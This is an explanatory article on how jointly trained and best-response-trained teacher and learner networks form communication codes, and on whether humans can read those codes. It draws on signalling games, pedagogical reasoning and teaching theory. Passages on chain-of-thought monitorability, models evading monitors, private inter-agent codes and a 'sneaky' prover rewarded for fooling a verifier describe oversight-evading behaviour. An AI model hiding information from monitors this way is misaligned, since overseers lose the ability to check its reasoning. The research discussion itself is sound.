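# Joint training and best-response training of a machine teacher and learner, and whether humans can read the code between them

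## The teacher, the learner and the two ways of training them

When two AI systems work on a task together and only one has the necessary information, that one has to pass it to the other. Machine learning researchers study how such pairs come to communicate and whether a person can follow the messages. Both depend largely on how the systems are trained. Developers can train the two at once, so that each adapts to the other, or train one first, hold it fixed, and then train the other to suit it.

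The difference can be illustrated with the rectangle game, a simple game from cognitive psychology described in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014). One player knows where a rectangle is on a board and marks points as inside or outside it. The other player has to work out the rectangle from those points. People who mark points inside the rectangle mostly put them in the corners. In *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017), two neural networks play a version in which the first can show only two points and the second must guess the rectangle from them.

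The teacher is the network that is given the rectangle, and the learner is the network that guesses it. The message is what the teacher sends to the learner. Here it is a pair of points; in other experiments it is a picture, a string of symbols, an English sentence or a list of numbers. The code is the teacher's mapping from rectangles to pairs of points, together with the learner's mapping from pairs of points back to rectangles. Research communities name the two roles differently. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) lists teacher and student, speaker and listener, and sender and receiver as equivalents, and work on checking a model's answers uses prover and verifier.

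A code depends on both how the teacher encodes a shape and how the learner decodes it. For example, a rectangle might have its left edge at 1, bottom edge at 2, right edge at 5 and top edge at 4. One teacher sends two opposite corners, (1, 2) and (5, 4). Another might swap the coordinates of each point and send (2, 1) and (4, 5). A learner that swaps them back recovers the same rectangle, so this teacher and learner do just as well. But both points now lie outside the rectangle, and a person who took them for corners would draw the wrong rectangle.

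The teacher and learner receive the same reward, which makes their interaction a common-payoff game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contrasts such games, where one player's unexpected mistake hurts both, with competitive games, where it benefits the other side. A shared reward removes any incentive to mislead the partner, but it does not depend on whether a third party can follow the exchange.

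The rectangle game is a reconstruction game, because the learner has to produce the target. Many experiments use a referential game instead, in which the learner picks the target out from alternatives. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) uses a version in which both agents see the same two pictures and only the teacher knows which one is the target. The teacher describes the target, the learner chooses a picture, and both receive the same positive or negative reward.

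### How a network learns from a loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights. To train one, a researcher defines a loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. Milli and colleagues describe each rectangle by the positions of its four edges, and their loss is the sum of the squared errors in the learner's guesses of those positions. For the rectangle above, a guess that puts the left edge at 0 instead of 1 and the top edge at 6 instead of 4, with the other two edges correct, has a loss of 1 + 4 = 5. The training software calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this with new rectangles.

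This calculation can run backwards through two networks in a row. The loss depends on the learner's guess, the guess depends on the points, and the points depend on the teacher's weights, so one loss can correct both networks. This works directly with coordinates because a coordinate can change by a small amount. In their survey of the field, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) note that such a continuous channel turns the two agents into one large network, with the message as one of its inner layers.

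Words and other discrete symbols cannot change by a small amount. Researchers therefore either approximate them with continuous values during training or use reinforcement learning, which makes a choice more likely after it leads to a reward. Under reinforcement learning, each agent learns only from the reward and treats its partner as part of the environment.

### Joint training and best-response training

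Joint training updates teacher and learner together on their shared success. In the rectangle game it runs as follows:

1. The software draws a batch of rectangles.
2. For each rectangle, the teacher receives the four edges and the learner's current guess, and produces a point. The learner updates its guess. The two then do the same for the second point.
3. The software computes the loss on the learner's final guess and adjusts the weights of both networks to reduce it.
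4. The cycle repeats until the loss stops falling.

An autoencoder learns in the same way. It is a network whose first half compresses an input into a short description and whose second half rebuilds the input from that description. *ELCC* (2024), a collection of languages that artificial agents have invented, draws the parallel for symbolic messages, where sender and receiver together form an autoencoder with a discrete bottleneck. The loss measures only the quality of the reconstruction, so the description can take any form that the second half can decode. OpenAI's *Interpretable machine learning through teaching* (2018), a plain-language account of the work by Milli and colleagues, gives the example of two dots that look random to a human but encode a particular rectangle's dimensions. Theorists of machine teaching have long called such solutions coding tricks, because the partners use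 a prearranged code to convey a concept through examples unrelated to its content.

Best-response training splits the process in two:

1. The software draws rectangles and, for each one, ten points at random from its interior. The learner guesses the rectangle, and the software adjusts the learner's weights until the loss stops falling.
2. The researcher freezes the learner, so that its weights no longer change.
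3. The teacher now enters the game and shows the frozen learner two points per rectangle. The software computes the same loss as in joint training but adjusts only the teacher's weights.

The difference is compact in symbols. Write $c$ for the rectangle, $T_\theta$ for the teacher with weights $\theta$, $S_\phi$ for the learner with weights $\phi$, and $L$ for the loss, and leave out the learner's intermediate guess. Joint training solves one problem over both sets of weights:

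$$\min_{\theta,\,\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\big[L(c,\; S_\phi(T_\theta(c)))\big]$$

Best-response training solves two problems in order, where $p(e \mid c)$ is the distribution of ordinary, randomly drawn examples $e$ of the concept:

$$\phi^{*} = \arg\min_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\; e \sim p(e \mid c)}\,\big[L(c,\; S_\phi(e))\big], \qquad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\big[L(c,\; S_{\phi^{*}}(T_\theta(c)))\big]$$

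The first of these problems does not involve the teacher, so the learner cannot adapt to a particular teacher. In that stage it sees only points inside the rectangle, and it learns to guess only rectangles that contain every point shown. A point outside would mislead it, so the teacher does best by showing points inside, and the most informative of those are opposite corners. Milli and colleagues reasoned this way, and their best-response teacher did settle close to opposite corners, while the jointly trained teacher's points followed no clear pattern.

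A learner from the first stage is a literal learner, which interprets messages as if they were unselected evidence. People are usually less naive. In the experiment by Shafto and colleagues, participants who believed that a teacher had chosen the points tended to draw rectangles with those points near the corners, while participants who had picked the points themselves did not. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) use the title phrase for the first group's kind of inference, in which the learner assumes that the evidence comes from a helpful teacher. The difference matters little for rectangles, because corners are both the best choice for a literal learner and what a person expects from a helpful teacher. The two may not coincide for other kinds of concept.

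### Frozen partners, human-like partners and alternating rounds

Freezing a partner stops it from adapting, but the habits it keeps depend on how it was trained. If a researcher froze the learner from a jointly trained pair and trained a new teacher against it, the new teacher would have to learn the old pair's private code. In the rectangle game, the frozen learner learns its habits from random examples, with no human data. For their picture game, Lazaridou and colleagues instead trained a learner on captions that people had written, then froze it. For each target, they chose the caption that shared the fewest words with captions of the other picture.

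The learner also has to stay frozen for the codes to be interpretable. Milli and colleagues tried an intermediate procedure, training the learner on random examples first and then training both networks jointly. The resulting codes were no more interpretable than those from joint training alone, so joint training evidently undid the learner's sensible starting point.

A partner that behaves like a human is a stronger requirement. To get one, Carroll and colleagues recorded people playing a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked* together, about sixteen games per kitchen layout, and trained a network to predict the players' moves. They then froze the network and trained an agent to cooperate with it. As in the rectangle game, the agent is a best response to a frozen partner, but this partner imitates people. In most layouts, the agent worked better with real people than agents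 trained only with other AI agents did.

A model trained to imitate people may not react as a person would. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, point out that a network trained on records of human play has no well-defined reaction to a convention that never occurs in the records. An agent trained with such an imitation can stumble on odd moves that happen to make the imitation play better. Those moves confuse real players, and some may quit because their partner seems to make no sense. Hu and colleagues therefore added a term to the training that favours moves humans would be likely to make. Freezing one agent prevents co-adaptation, the growth of habits that work only between partners trained together, but the other agent can still learn to exploit the frozen agent's quirks.

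In alternating rounds, one agent is frozen while the other trains. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) applies this method to language models. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school mathematics problems, and a smaller model, the verifier, scores how convincing they are. In each round, the verifier first trains on a mix of correct and incorrect solutions from an initial prover and the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against the fixed verifier. Both models start each round from their original weights, and only the verifier's training data changes between rounds.

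One model is always frozen while the other trains. Over several rounds, though, each model trains against updated versions of the other, so the two can adapt to each other in a way that a single best response does not allow. The game is also not common-payoff, because half of the time the prover has a "sneaky" role and is rewarded for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts. The experiment's results therefore cannot be attributed to freezing alone. For teaching by examples, Milli and colleagues found that further best-response rounds did not improve interpretability over a single round.

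### What makes a message readable

A message is readable if a human who receives it draws the same conclusion as the intended learner. Papers also use the terms "interpretable" and "legible", with varying definitions.

Readability matters to anyone who wants to inspect what machines tell each other, because the messages are often almost all they have to go on. The pair's task score doesn't show whether the messages are readable, since partners with a private code can score as well as partners whose messages anyone could follow. Lazaridou and Baroni write that agents develop a code that is sufficient for their task, and that "hoping that such code will possess further desirable characteristics is wishful thinking". *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety concern for the reasoning that language models write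 before they answer. If a harmful plan requires reasoning, a monitor can catch it only if the incriminating reasoning appears in the text in a form the monitor can read. The same condition applies to messages between agents. Readable messages can still deceive, and Emmons and colleagues stress that their measures don't replace tests against models that deliberately evade a monitor.

Researchers measure readability in three main ways. One is likeness to a strategy that humans would choose. For rectangles, Milli and colleagues add the distances between the teacher's two points and the nearest pair of opposite corners:

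$$d(e, c) = \min_{(s_1, s_2)}\; \lVert e_1 - s_1 \rVert + \lVert e_2 - s_2 \rVert$$

Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the points shown, and the minimum is over all pairs of opposite corners of rectangle $c$. The measure is exact and easy to compute, but it requires knowing the human strategy in advance. It would also give a poor score to an unusual strategy that people could understand.

Counting how often people reach the right answer from the messages comes closer to the definition. In the picture game of Lazaridou and colleagues, a person reads the teacher's description and picks one of two pictures, so guessing would succeed half the time. The researchers mixed descriptions from several teachers within a session to keep participants from learning one teacher's peculiarities. Such tests cost more, and what they measure depends on the question participants are asked. Kirchner and colleagues gave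 people 45 seconds to judge whether a solution was correct, which tests whether the text helps a reader catch errors. Milli and colleagues ran human tests on two of their other tasks but not on the rectangle game, so the evidence that its code is readable comes from the distance to the corners.

When the messages are sentences, researchers can also measure how close they are to human language. Lazaridou and colleagues gauge a sentence's fluency by its probability under a language model trained on human text. They gauge whether it fits the target picture by its probability given that picture, and they count the words it shares with captions that people wrote. These scores can be used to detect language drift, which occurs when a trained agent's language moves away from human usage in grammar or meaning.

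Scores for closeness to human language can miss pragmatic drift, in which a sentence stays fluent and true but the teacher and learner take it to mean something a human would not. In one test game, the teacher's message was "Mike has a hat". This was true of both pictures, so a person could only guess between them, yet the jointly trained learner chose correctly. The message had evidently come to carry extra information between the two agents, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture.

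Tests with human readers are slow, so recent work often uses a language model instead. Emmons and colleagues have a model grade reasoning from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a human could follow it) and, separately, on coverage (whether it contains all the steps a human would need to reach the answer). Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, object that a capable grader is a poor guide to what a weaker reader can use. They give a weaker model progressively longer portions of the reasoning and record how often it finds the correct answer.

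The same system can do well on one measure and poorly on another. Emmons and colleagues' grader gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, 99.7% of the maximum score for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. Roytburg and colleagues compared twelve models on a partly different set of problems, and GPT-OSS-120B had the highest accuracy but ranked eleventh for how much its reasoning helped a weaker model.

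## Theory: why joint training leaves the code open and a literal learner narrows it

Two networks trained jointly can settle on any code that works, and usually many codes work equally well. David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) is the classic philosophical analysis of such situations. In one of its examples, the telephone service in Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes, and residents got into the habit of letting the original caller ring back while the other person waited. The opposite habit would have worked almost as well, but each person had to do whatever fitted the other's habit. Lewis calls a regularity like this a convention because everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it provided the others do.

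On this account, a population's use of Welsh rather than some other language is also a convention, although nobody agreed to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts that earlier philosophers doubted language could rest on convention, because people would have needed a language to make the agreement. Lewis replied that precedent is enough. People keep doing what has worked because they expect others to do the same. Joint training affects two networks similarly, moving each towards whatever currently works with the other.

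### Signalling games and the number of perfect codes

Lewis applied the idea to messages in what is now called a signalling game. The teacher sees which of $n$ equally likely states holds and sends one of $n$ signals, which have no prior meaning. The learner sees only the signal and chooses one of $n$ acts. Each state has one correct act, and both players receive 1 if the learner chooses it and 0 otherwise.

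A model description from NetLogo, a program for building simulations, uses the example of the lanterns of the American Revolution. Watchers in Boston would hang one lantern if British troops were coming by land, two if by sea and none if they were not coming. Two lanterns don't need to look like a boat to mean "by sea". With three states and three signals, there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways to give each state its own signal, and all six work perfectly if both sides use the same one. With $n$ states and $n$ signals, there are $n!$ perfect codes (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $n$), which is 3,628,800 for ten states.

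A short calculation shows why the reward cannot favour one of them. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability that the teacher sends signal $j$ in state $i$, and $Q_{ji}$ the probability that the learner responds to signal $j$ with the act for state $i$. The expected reward is

$$U(P,Q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}P_{ij}\,Q_{ji}$$

The signals can be renumbered for both players, so that the teacher sends signal 2 wherever it used to send signal 1, the learner reads signal 2 as it used to read signal 1, and so on. The reward stays the same because the sum contains the same terms in a different order. If one of these codes is the one humans use, it gets the same reward as the others.

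This symmetry requires every signal to carry the same penalty and to arrive equally reliably. If the reward penalises long signals more, it favours codes that use short signals for common states. It still doesn't distinguish between codes that are equally short, and the penalty doesn't depend on what a human would understand by a signal.

Now suppose an outsider reads the lanterns using one of the six codes, chosen at random. One of the six matches the pair's code on all three states, three match it on one state, and two match it on none. On average the outsider gets (3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 1 state right out of three. For any $n$, the outsider has a $1/n$ chance of reading each signal correctly, which is no better than guessing without looking at the lanterns.

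### Six codes for two concepts

Unlike lanterns, examples already fit some concepts and not others. Suppose the concepts are "animals that fly" (concept 1) and "animals that swim" (concept 2), and the teacher may show one of three animals: a sparrow (example a), a duck (example b) or a trout (example c). The sparrow only flies, the trout only swims and the duck does both, so concept 1 fits a and b, and concept 2 fits b and c.

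The teacher needs a different animal for each concept. It has three choices for flying and then two for swimming, which makes six possible codes. A learner trained jointly with the teacher can decode any of them perfectly. A literal learner takes the sparrow to mean flying and the trout to mean swimming. When shown the duck, it is right half the time, because a duck fits both concepts equally well.

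| Animal shown for "fly" | Animal shown for "swim" | Jointly trained learner | Literal learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| sparrow (a) | trout (c) | 100% | 100% |
| sparrow (a) | duck (b) | 100% | 75% |
| duck (b) | trout (c) | 100% | 75% |
| duck (b) | sparrow (a) | 100% | 25% |
| trout (c) | duck (b) | 100% | 25% |
| trout (c) | sparrow (a) | 100% | 0% |

In the second row, for example, the literal learner always gets "fly" right from the sparrow and gets "swim" right half the time from the duck, for an average of 75%. Its average over the six codes is 50%. If joint training were equally likely to end in any of the six, a person who interpreted the animals literally would on average do no better than tossing a coin.

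Best-response training removes the choice between codes. A teacher conveying "fly" to a frozen literal learner succeeds 100% of the time with the sparrow, 50% with the duck and never with the trout. For "swim" the figures are reversed. The best response is therefore the sparrow for "fly" and the trout for "swim", and a teacher that uses any other code gets less reward. A person who knows the same facts about the animals would read that code correctly.

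This works only if the messages have some meaning before the game begins and the person agrees with the learner about which examples fit which concepts. If the messages were lanterns, and the learner was trained beforehand on lanterns hung at random, it would have nothing to learn, and freezing it would not steer the teacher towards a sensible code. If the learner's early training had taught it that trout fly, the teacher's best response when teaching the concept of flying animals would be to show it trout, which would confuse a person.

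### Teachers and learners who reason about each other

Shafto and colleagues put the reasoning of a helpful teacher, and of a learner who expects help, into a pair of equations. For a concept $c$ and an example $e$,

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(e\mid c)\;\propto\;P_{\text{learner}}(c\mid e)^{\alpha},\qquad P_{\text{learner}}(c\mid e)\;\propto\;P_{\text{teacher}}(e\mid c)\,P(c)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "in proportion to". The teacher's probabilities are scaled to add up to 1 over the examples, and the learner's to add up to 1 over the concepts. $P(c)$ is the probability the learner gives concept $c$ before seeing the example. The teacher gives higher probability to examples that are more likely to lead the learner to the right concept. The learner uses Bayes' theorem to calculate how likely each concept is, given that a helpful teacher chose this example.

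The number $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher prefers the best examples. When $\alpha$ is very large, the teacher shows only the best one. When it is close to 0, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit. Shafto and colleagues set it to 1 throughout. They argue that a teacher who always picks the best example must know the learner's assumptions exactly, whereas a teacher with a weaker preference can get them slightly wrong and still teach well.

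Each equation needs the other's answer, so the calculation has to start from a guess. One pass through the animal example runs as follows:

1. Assume a teacher who picks at random among the animals that fit. For "fly" it shows the sparrow or the duck with probability 1/2 each, and for "swim" the duck or the trout with probability 1/2 each.
2. Work out what a learner should conclude from this teacher if both concepts are equally likely. A sparrow means "fly" for certain and a trout means "swim" for certain. A duck is equally likely under both, so each concept has probability 1/2. This is the literal learner.
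3. Work out how a teacher should choose for this learner. For "fly", the sparrow has weight 1, the duck 1/2 and the trout 0. With $\alpha = 1$, the teacher shows the sparrow with probability 2/3 and the duck with probability 1/3. For "swim", it shows the trout with probability 2/3 and the duck with probability 1/3.

The learner now identifies the concept with probability 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/6, up from 3/4 with randomly chosen animals. With $\alpha = 2$, the duck's weight falls to 1/4, the teacher shows the sparrow with probability 4/5, and the learner succeeds with probability 9/10. As $\alpha$ grows, the teacher approaches the best response from the table. Milli and colleagues point out that best-response training is analogous to one such pass, and tested whether a single pass is enough for neural networks.

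A second pass changes nothing here, because a duck remains equally likely under both concepts. In other cases, further passes matter a lot. *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (Wang, Paranamana and Shafto, 2018) gives an example with two concepts and two pieces of data, where one piece fits both concepts and the other fits only one. The words "some" and "all" have this structure. "Some have left" is true whether all the guests have left or only a few, while "all have left" is true only in the first case.

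A literal learner who hears "some" gives "all" and "not all" a probability of 1/2 each. A learner who reasons about the speaker notices that someone who meant "all" would probably have said so. With each round of this reasoning, the probability that "some" means "not all" rises, from 1/2 to 3/4, 5/6 and 7/8, approaching 1. A literal learner stays at 1/2, so even the best teacher gets "all" across every time but "not all" only half the time, an average of 75%.

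### Why the starting guess decides the code

Shafto and colleagues note that the equations have many solutions. In the animal example, suppose the starting teacher had swapped the sparrow and the trout, showing a trout or a duck for "fly" and a sparrow or a duck for "swim". The same arithmetic then gives a teacher who shows a trout for "fly" with probability 2/3, and a learner who understands that teacher. This pair also satisfies the equations and succeeds 5/6 of the time. Relabelling leaves the equations unchanged, just as it left the reward unchanged in the signalling game.

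If the teacher starts by picking one of the three animals at random, whatever the concept, the learner can only guess. The teacher then has no reason to prefer one animal, so neither changes strategy. This is also a solution, with a success rate of 50%.

When the teacher strongly prefers the best example, a slight initial preference for one code can decide which code training produces. Take two concepts and two examples, and let $p$ be the probability that the teacher shows the first example for the first concept and the second example for the second. When $\alpha = 1$, every value of $p$ is a solution, so $p$ stays at its starting value. When $\alpha = 2$, a start at $p = 0.6$ moves to 0.69, then to 0.84 and on towards 1, while a start at 0.4 moves to 0.31, then to 0.16 and on towards 0. Both limits are perfect codes, with the examples swapped between the concepts.

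Shafto and colleagues therefore specify the starting point for the reasoning as the examples a random process would produce. For rectangles, these are points drawn at random and correctly labelled as inside or outside. From there, the reasoning leads to points near opposite corners. In the experiment, 87% of the inside points people chose were also in the corners, after adjusting for area. If the starting examples had used swapped coordinates, the reasoning would have led to correspondingly swapped corners.

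The meaning in the starting guess also persists through every later pass. If the first teacher never shows a trout for "fly", the learner gives "fly" a probability of 0 after seeing a trout, and the next teacher has no reason to show one. An example that is false at the start therefore stays out of the code. This is the theoretical reason for training the learner on ordinary examples first.

Wang and colleagues later worked out when the reasoning converges. They write the starting guess as a table with a row for each example and a column for each concept. Dividing each row by its total gives the learner's conclusions, and dividing each column by its total gives the teacher's choices. With $\alpha = 1$ and equal priors, the recursion alternates between these two steps, a procedure called Sinkhorn iteration. They proved that it converges for every table without an empty row or column, and that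 the starting table determines the result, although the equations by themselves allow many solutions.

They also worked out which starts lead to the same end when there are as many examples as concepts. For a table with two rows and two columns, everything depends on one number, the product of the entries on one diagonal divided by the product on the other. The tables

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

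both have a ratio of 4, and both lead to $p = 2/3$. Swapping the columns turns the ratio into 1/4 and leads to the opposite lean, $p = 1/3$.

In these square tables, the pair communicates perfectly if and only if there is exactly one way to give each concept a fitting example of its own. "Some" and "all" meet this condition, because "some" is the only example that fits "not all", which leaves "all" for the other case. When several pairings fit, the recursion spreads its probability over them and some confusion remains.

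Unequal priors came next. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, treat the problem as one of optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a pile of earth into a new shape at the lowest cost. Here the "earth" is probability, which a plan $X$ moves between concepts and examples:

$$X^{(\lambda)}=\arg\min_{X}\;\Big\{\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}X_{ij}-\frac{1}{\lambda}H(X)\Big\}$$

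$X_{ij}$ is the joint probability of example $i$ and concept $j$, and the totals for each example and each concept must match the priors. The cost $C_{ij}$ is low when example $i$ is easy to show and makes the learner believe concept $j$. The entropy term $H(X)$ favors spreading the probability out, and a larger $\lambda$ weakens this effect. The entropy term also makes the best plan unique for given costs and priors. The earlier recursion is the case $\lambda = 1$.

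Wang and colleagues proved that the best plan changes only slightly when the priors or the starting table change slightly. This helps a human reader whose assumptions are close to the learner's, but not one who starts with the sparrow and the trout swapped. They also found that models that stop after a step or two, as best-response training does, are in many cases far from optimal and much more sensitive to mistakes about the partner than the full recursion is.

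### Coding tricks in formal learning theory

Learning theorists encountered private codes when they tried to count how many examples a teacher needs. In their setting, a concept is a set of items, and an example is an item labelled as inside or outside the set. The count becomes meaningless if teacher and learner may arrange anything they like. *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (Kirkpatrick, Simon and Zilles, 2019) describes a pair that agrees on a numbering of the items and the concepts, then uses item 1 as the code for concept 1, item 2 for concept 2 and so on. One example is then always enough, whatever the concepts are.

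Early definitions avoided such tricks by requiring the examples to rule out every other concept. A literal learner then always succeeds, but may need a very large number of examples. Suppose the possible concepts are "nothing" and each of $m$ single items. One example is enough to teach a single item, but to teach "nothing", the teacher has to label all $m$ items as outside the concept. A learner who assumes "nothing" unless told otherwise needs no examples for it, and most people would consider that assumption reasonable, not a trick. It is difficult to allow assumptions like this one without also allowing numbered lists.

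The most widely used answer, from Goldman and Mathias (1996), sets two conditions. The teacher's examples must be labelled correctly for the concept. If the learner identifies the concept from those examples, it must also identify it from any larger set that includes them and is still labelled correctly for the concept. As *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching* (2022) explains, extra evidence for a guess should not make the learner abandon it.

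In the animal example, showing an animal amounts to labelling it as a member of the concept, so showing a sparrow for "swim" or a trout for "fly" is a false label. This removes the last three codes in the table. The other three pass both parts. For example, one code uses the sparrow for "fly" and the duck for "swim". If the learner sees a duck and a trout together, the trout confirms "swim". If it sees a sparrow and a duck, "swim" is no longer possible, so the learner can answer "fly" without contradicting itself. On the three remaining codes, a literal learner averages 83% instead of 50%.

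The requirement about larger sets removes no further codes here, but it does once a second animal, such as a goose, fits both concepts. With the goose added, the teacher has 4 × 3 = 12 perfect codes, seven of which use only correct labels. Two of those seven use the duck for one concept and the goose for the other. Their messages are all true, but which animal stands for which concept is an arbitrary convention. A learner that sees a duck and a goose together would have to answer "fly" and "swim" at once, so the requirement rules out these two codes and leaves five.

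Kirkpatrick and colleagues proved that, in general, a teacher's choice of examples satisfies Goldman and Mathias's definition for some learner exactly when no two concepts clash. Two concepts clash if the examples chosen for each are also correct for the other, as with the duck and the goose. No-clash teaching, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues call it, only has to avoid such clashes. In the worst case, it needs the fewest examples of any method that meets the definition.

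A code can avoid all clashes and still be unreadable, as one of their own examples shows. The numbers 1 to 4 are arranged in a circle, and the concepts are the four pairs of neighbours: {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}. The teacher shows one number to identify a pair. Of the 24 perfect codes, only two use correct labels, meaning that the number shown always belongs to the pair. Going round the circle, one code shows the first number of each pair and the other shows the second. Neither code has a clash, but a person who expects the first number and receives the second gets every pair wrong. A literal learner gets half of them right under either code.

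The recursion doesn't help here because the circle is symmetric. Each number fits two pairs equally well at the start, and the recursion never changes that. The teacher can remove the ambiguity by showing both numbers in the pair, which any literal reader would understand, but this takes a second example.

Other theorists have proposed stricter rules. In the summary by Milli and colleagues, Zilles and co-workers (2011) require the method to work however the concepts or examples are ordered, a rule aimed at numbered lists. Ott and Stephan (2002) require the learner to cope with both the original concepts and transformed versions of them. Angluin and Kriķis (1997) give the teacher and learner incompatible ways of describing the concepts, so that they have no common list to refer to. There is still no agreed definition of a coding trick. All of these rules restrict what the teacher and learner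 may arrange between themselves, and none involves a human reader.

*On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, 2026) reports that Goldman and Mathias's rule was still the most commonly accepted one in October 2026. Theorists still did not know whether no-clash teaching ever needs more examples than the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of how hard a set of concepts is to learn from random examples. The paper settles the question for one family of concepts, in which each concept consists of a point and its direct neighbours in a network that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines. Two examples per concept are always enough, but deciding whether one would be enough is NP-complete, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case. So the shortest code without tricks can be hard to find even when the rules are clear.

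### Which codes training finds

Counting the possible codes does not predict which one a pair will learn. Theorists have studied simple forms of adaptation in signalling games, mostly to find out whether they reach a perfect code at all. In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more than average become more common. Skyrms, in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, reports that in simple cases almost every starting point leads to a perfect code. But Huttegger (2007) showed that evolution can also lead to partial communication, although small random changes can move a population out of it. Shearer, in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*, proved that one learning rule always reaches a perfect code when there are as many signals as states.

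A proof of this kind does not show which of the $n!$ codes the players will reach. If the learning rule treats all signals alike and the players start without a preference, symmetry makes every perfect code equally likely. An outsider's average of $1/n$ then applies to the codes the players learn.

A neural network's structure, initial weights and gradient updates may make some codes much easier to learn than others. In the rectangle game, a network whose output varies smoothly would probably learn to swap two coordinates more easily than to scatter neighbouring rectangles across the board. The 50% average for the six animal codes weights each code equally, but a real pair of networks may be more likely to settle on some codes than others.

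The theory of teaching has covered gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, only in restricted settings. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) analyses a fixed learner that uses gradient descent on a linear model. At each step the teacher picks the example that brings the learner's weights closest to the target weights. Under suitable conditions, the learner learns exponentially faster this way than from random examples. The teacher knows the target weights and calculates its choices, so it does not develop a code through training.

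Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, note that the exact recursion is practical only for finite sets of concepts, which excludes learning the weights of a neural network. They replace it with a learner that also learns from the teacher's choice of one example over the others in the same batch, and they prove that under mild assumptions it learns faster than one that ignores this choice. Their teacher still follows a fixed selection rule that assumes a naive learner. Neither analysis covers two neural networks that change together, so the code such a pair settles on has to be found by experiment.

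## Theory: what partners gain and lose by adapting to each other

A private code can be worth something to the pair that uses it. Let $H$ and $R$ be the strategies of two partners, and let $U(H,R)$ be the expected reward, which both of them receive. For any fixed strategy $\bar H$,

$$\max_{H,\,R}\,U(H,R)\;\ge\;\max_{R}\,U(\bar H,R)$$

The left side is the highest reward that any pair can earn. The right side is the highest reward that $R$ can earn with the fixed partner $\bar H$. The inequality holds because the left-hand maximum also covers every pair that includes $\bar H$. Fixing a partner therefore never raises the best possible reward and may lower it, although training may not find the best strategies in either case.

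Sometimes the pair loses nothing, as in the game with flying and swimming animals. With "some" and "all", the pair loses up to 25 percentage points when the learner is literal. Language models trained to write solutions that a weaker model can check also lose some accuracy.

Both sides of the inequality measure reward earned with the intended partner, so a pair can reach the maximum on the left even if its members fail completely with anyone else.

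### A human who knows the goal and a robot that does not

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a case in which the teacher has to convey the goal itself. A human teacher and a robot learner act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The human's actions serve as messages to the robot.

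In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a machine observes a person and infers the reward that person is pursuing, assuming they act as an expert would with nobody watching. But watching an expert make coffee efficiently is a poor way to learn how to make it. A good teacher would also show the machine where the spare supplies are and what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

In the paper's worked example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

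Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so that staples are worth slightly more. An expert makes two staples and earns 1.02. A robot that expects expert behaviour learns only that $\theta$ is below 0.5, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the human's items earn 1.00, but the robot concludes that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The pair's total is then about 4 higher, even after subtracting the 0.02 lost on the human's items.

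The same arithmetic gives the best rule for every $\theta$. One of each leads to a total of 51, and two of the more valuable item lead to 92 times its value. The human should therefore make one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would do so only at 0.5. Averaged over all $\theta$, the best rule raises the total from 69 to only about 69.3, because it differs from the expert's rule over a narrow range.

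Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two kinds of teaching in a grid navigation task. A simulated human steered the robot for the first half of the game, and the robot then continued alone from a random position. Rewards depended on either 3 or 10 features of the map, with 500 random reward settings tested for each. The expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there. The instructive demonstration, an approximate best response to the robot's way of learning, also visited other rewarding places.

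Instructive demonstrations did better on all three measures, including regret, which is the reward the robot loses by not knowing the true goal. The differences were far larger than chance would explain (F > 962 and p < .0001 for each measure). In a follow-up, the robot did best when it expected the human to be good at the task but not perfect. If it expected perfection, it predicted the same path for many goals, so the human could not signal which one was right.

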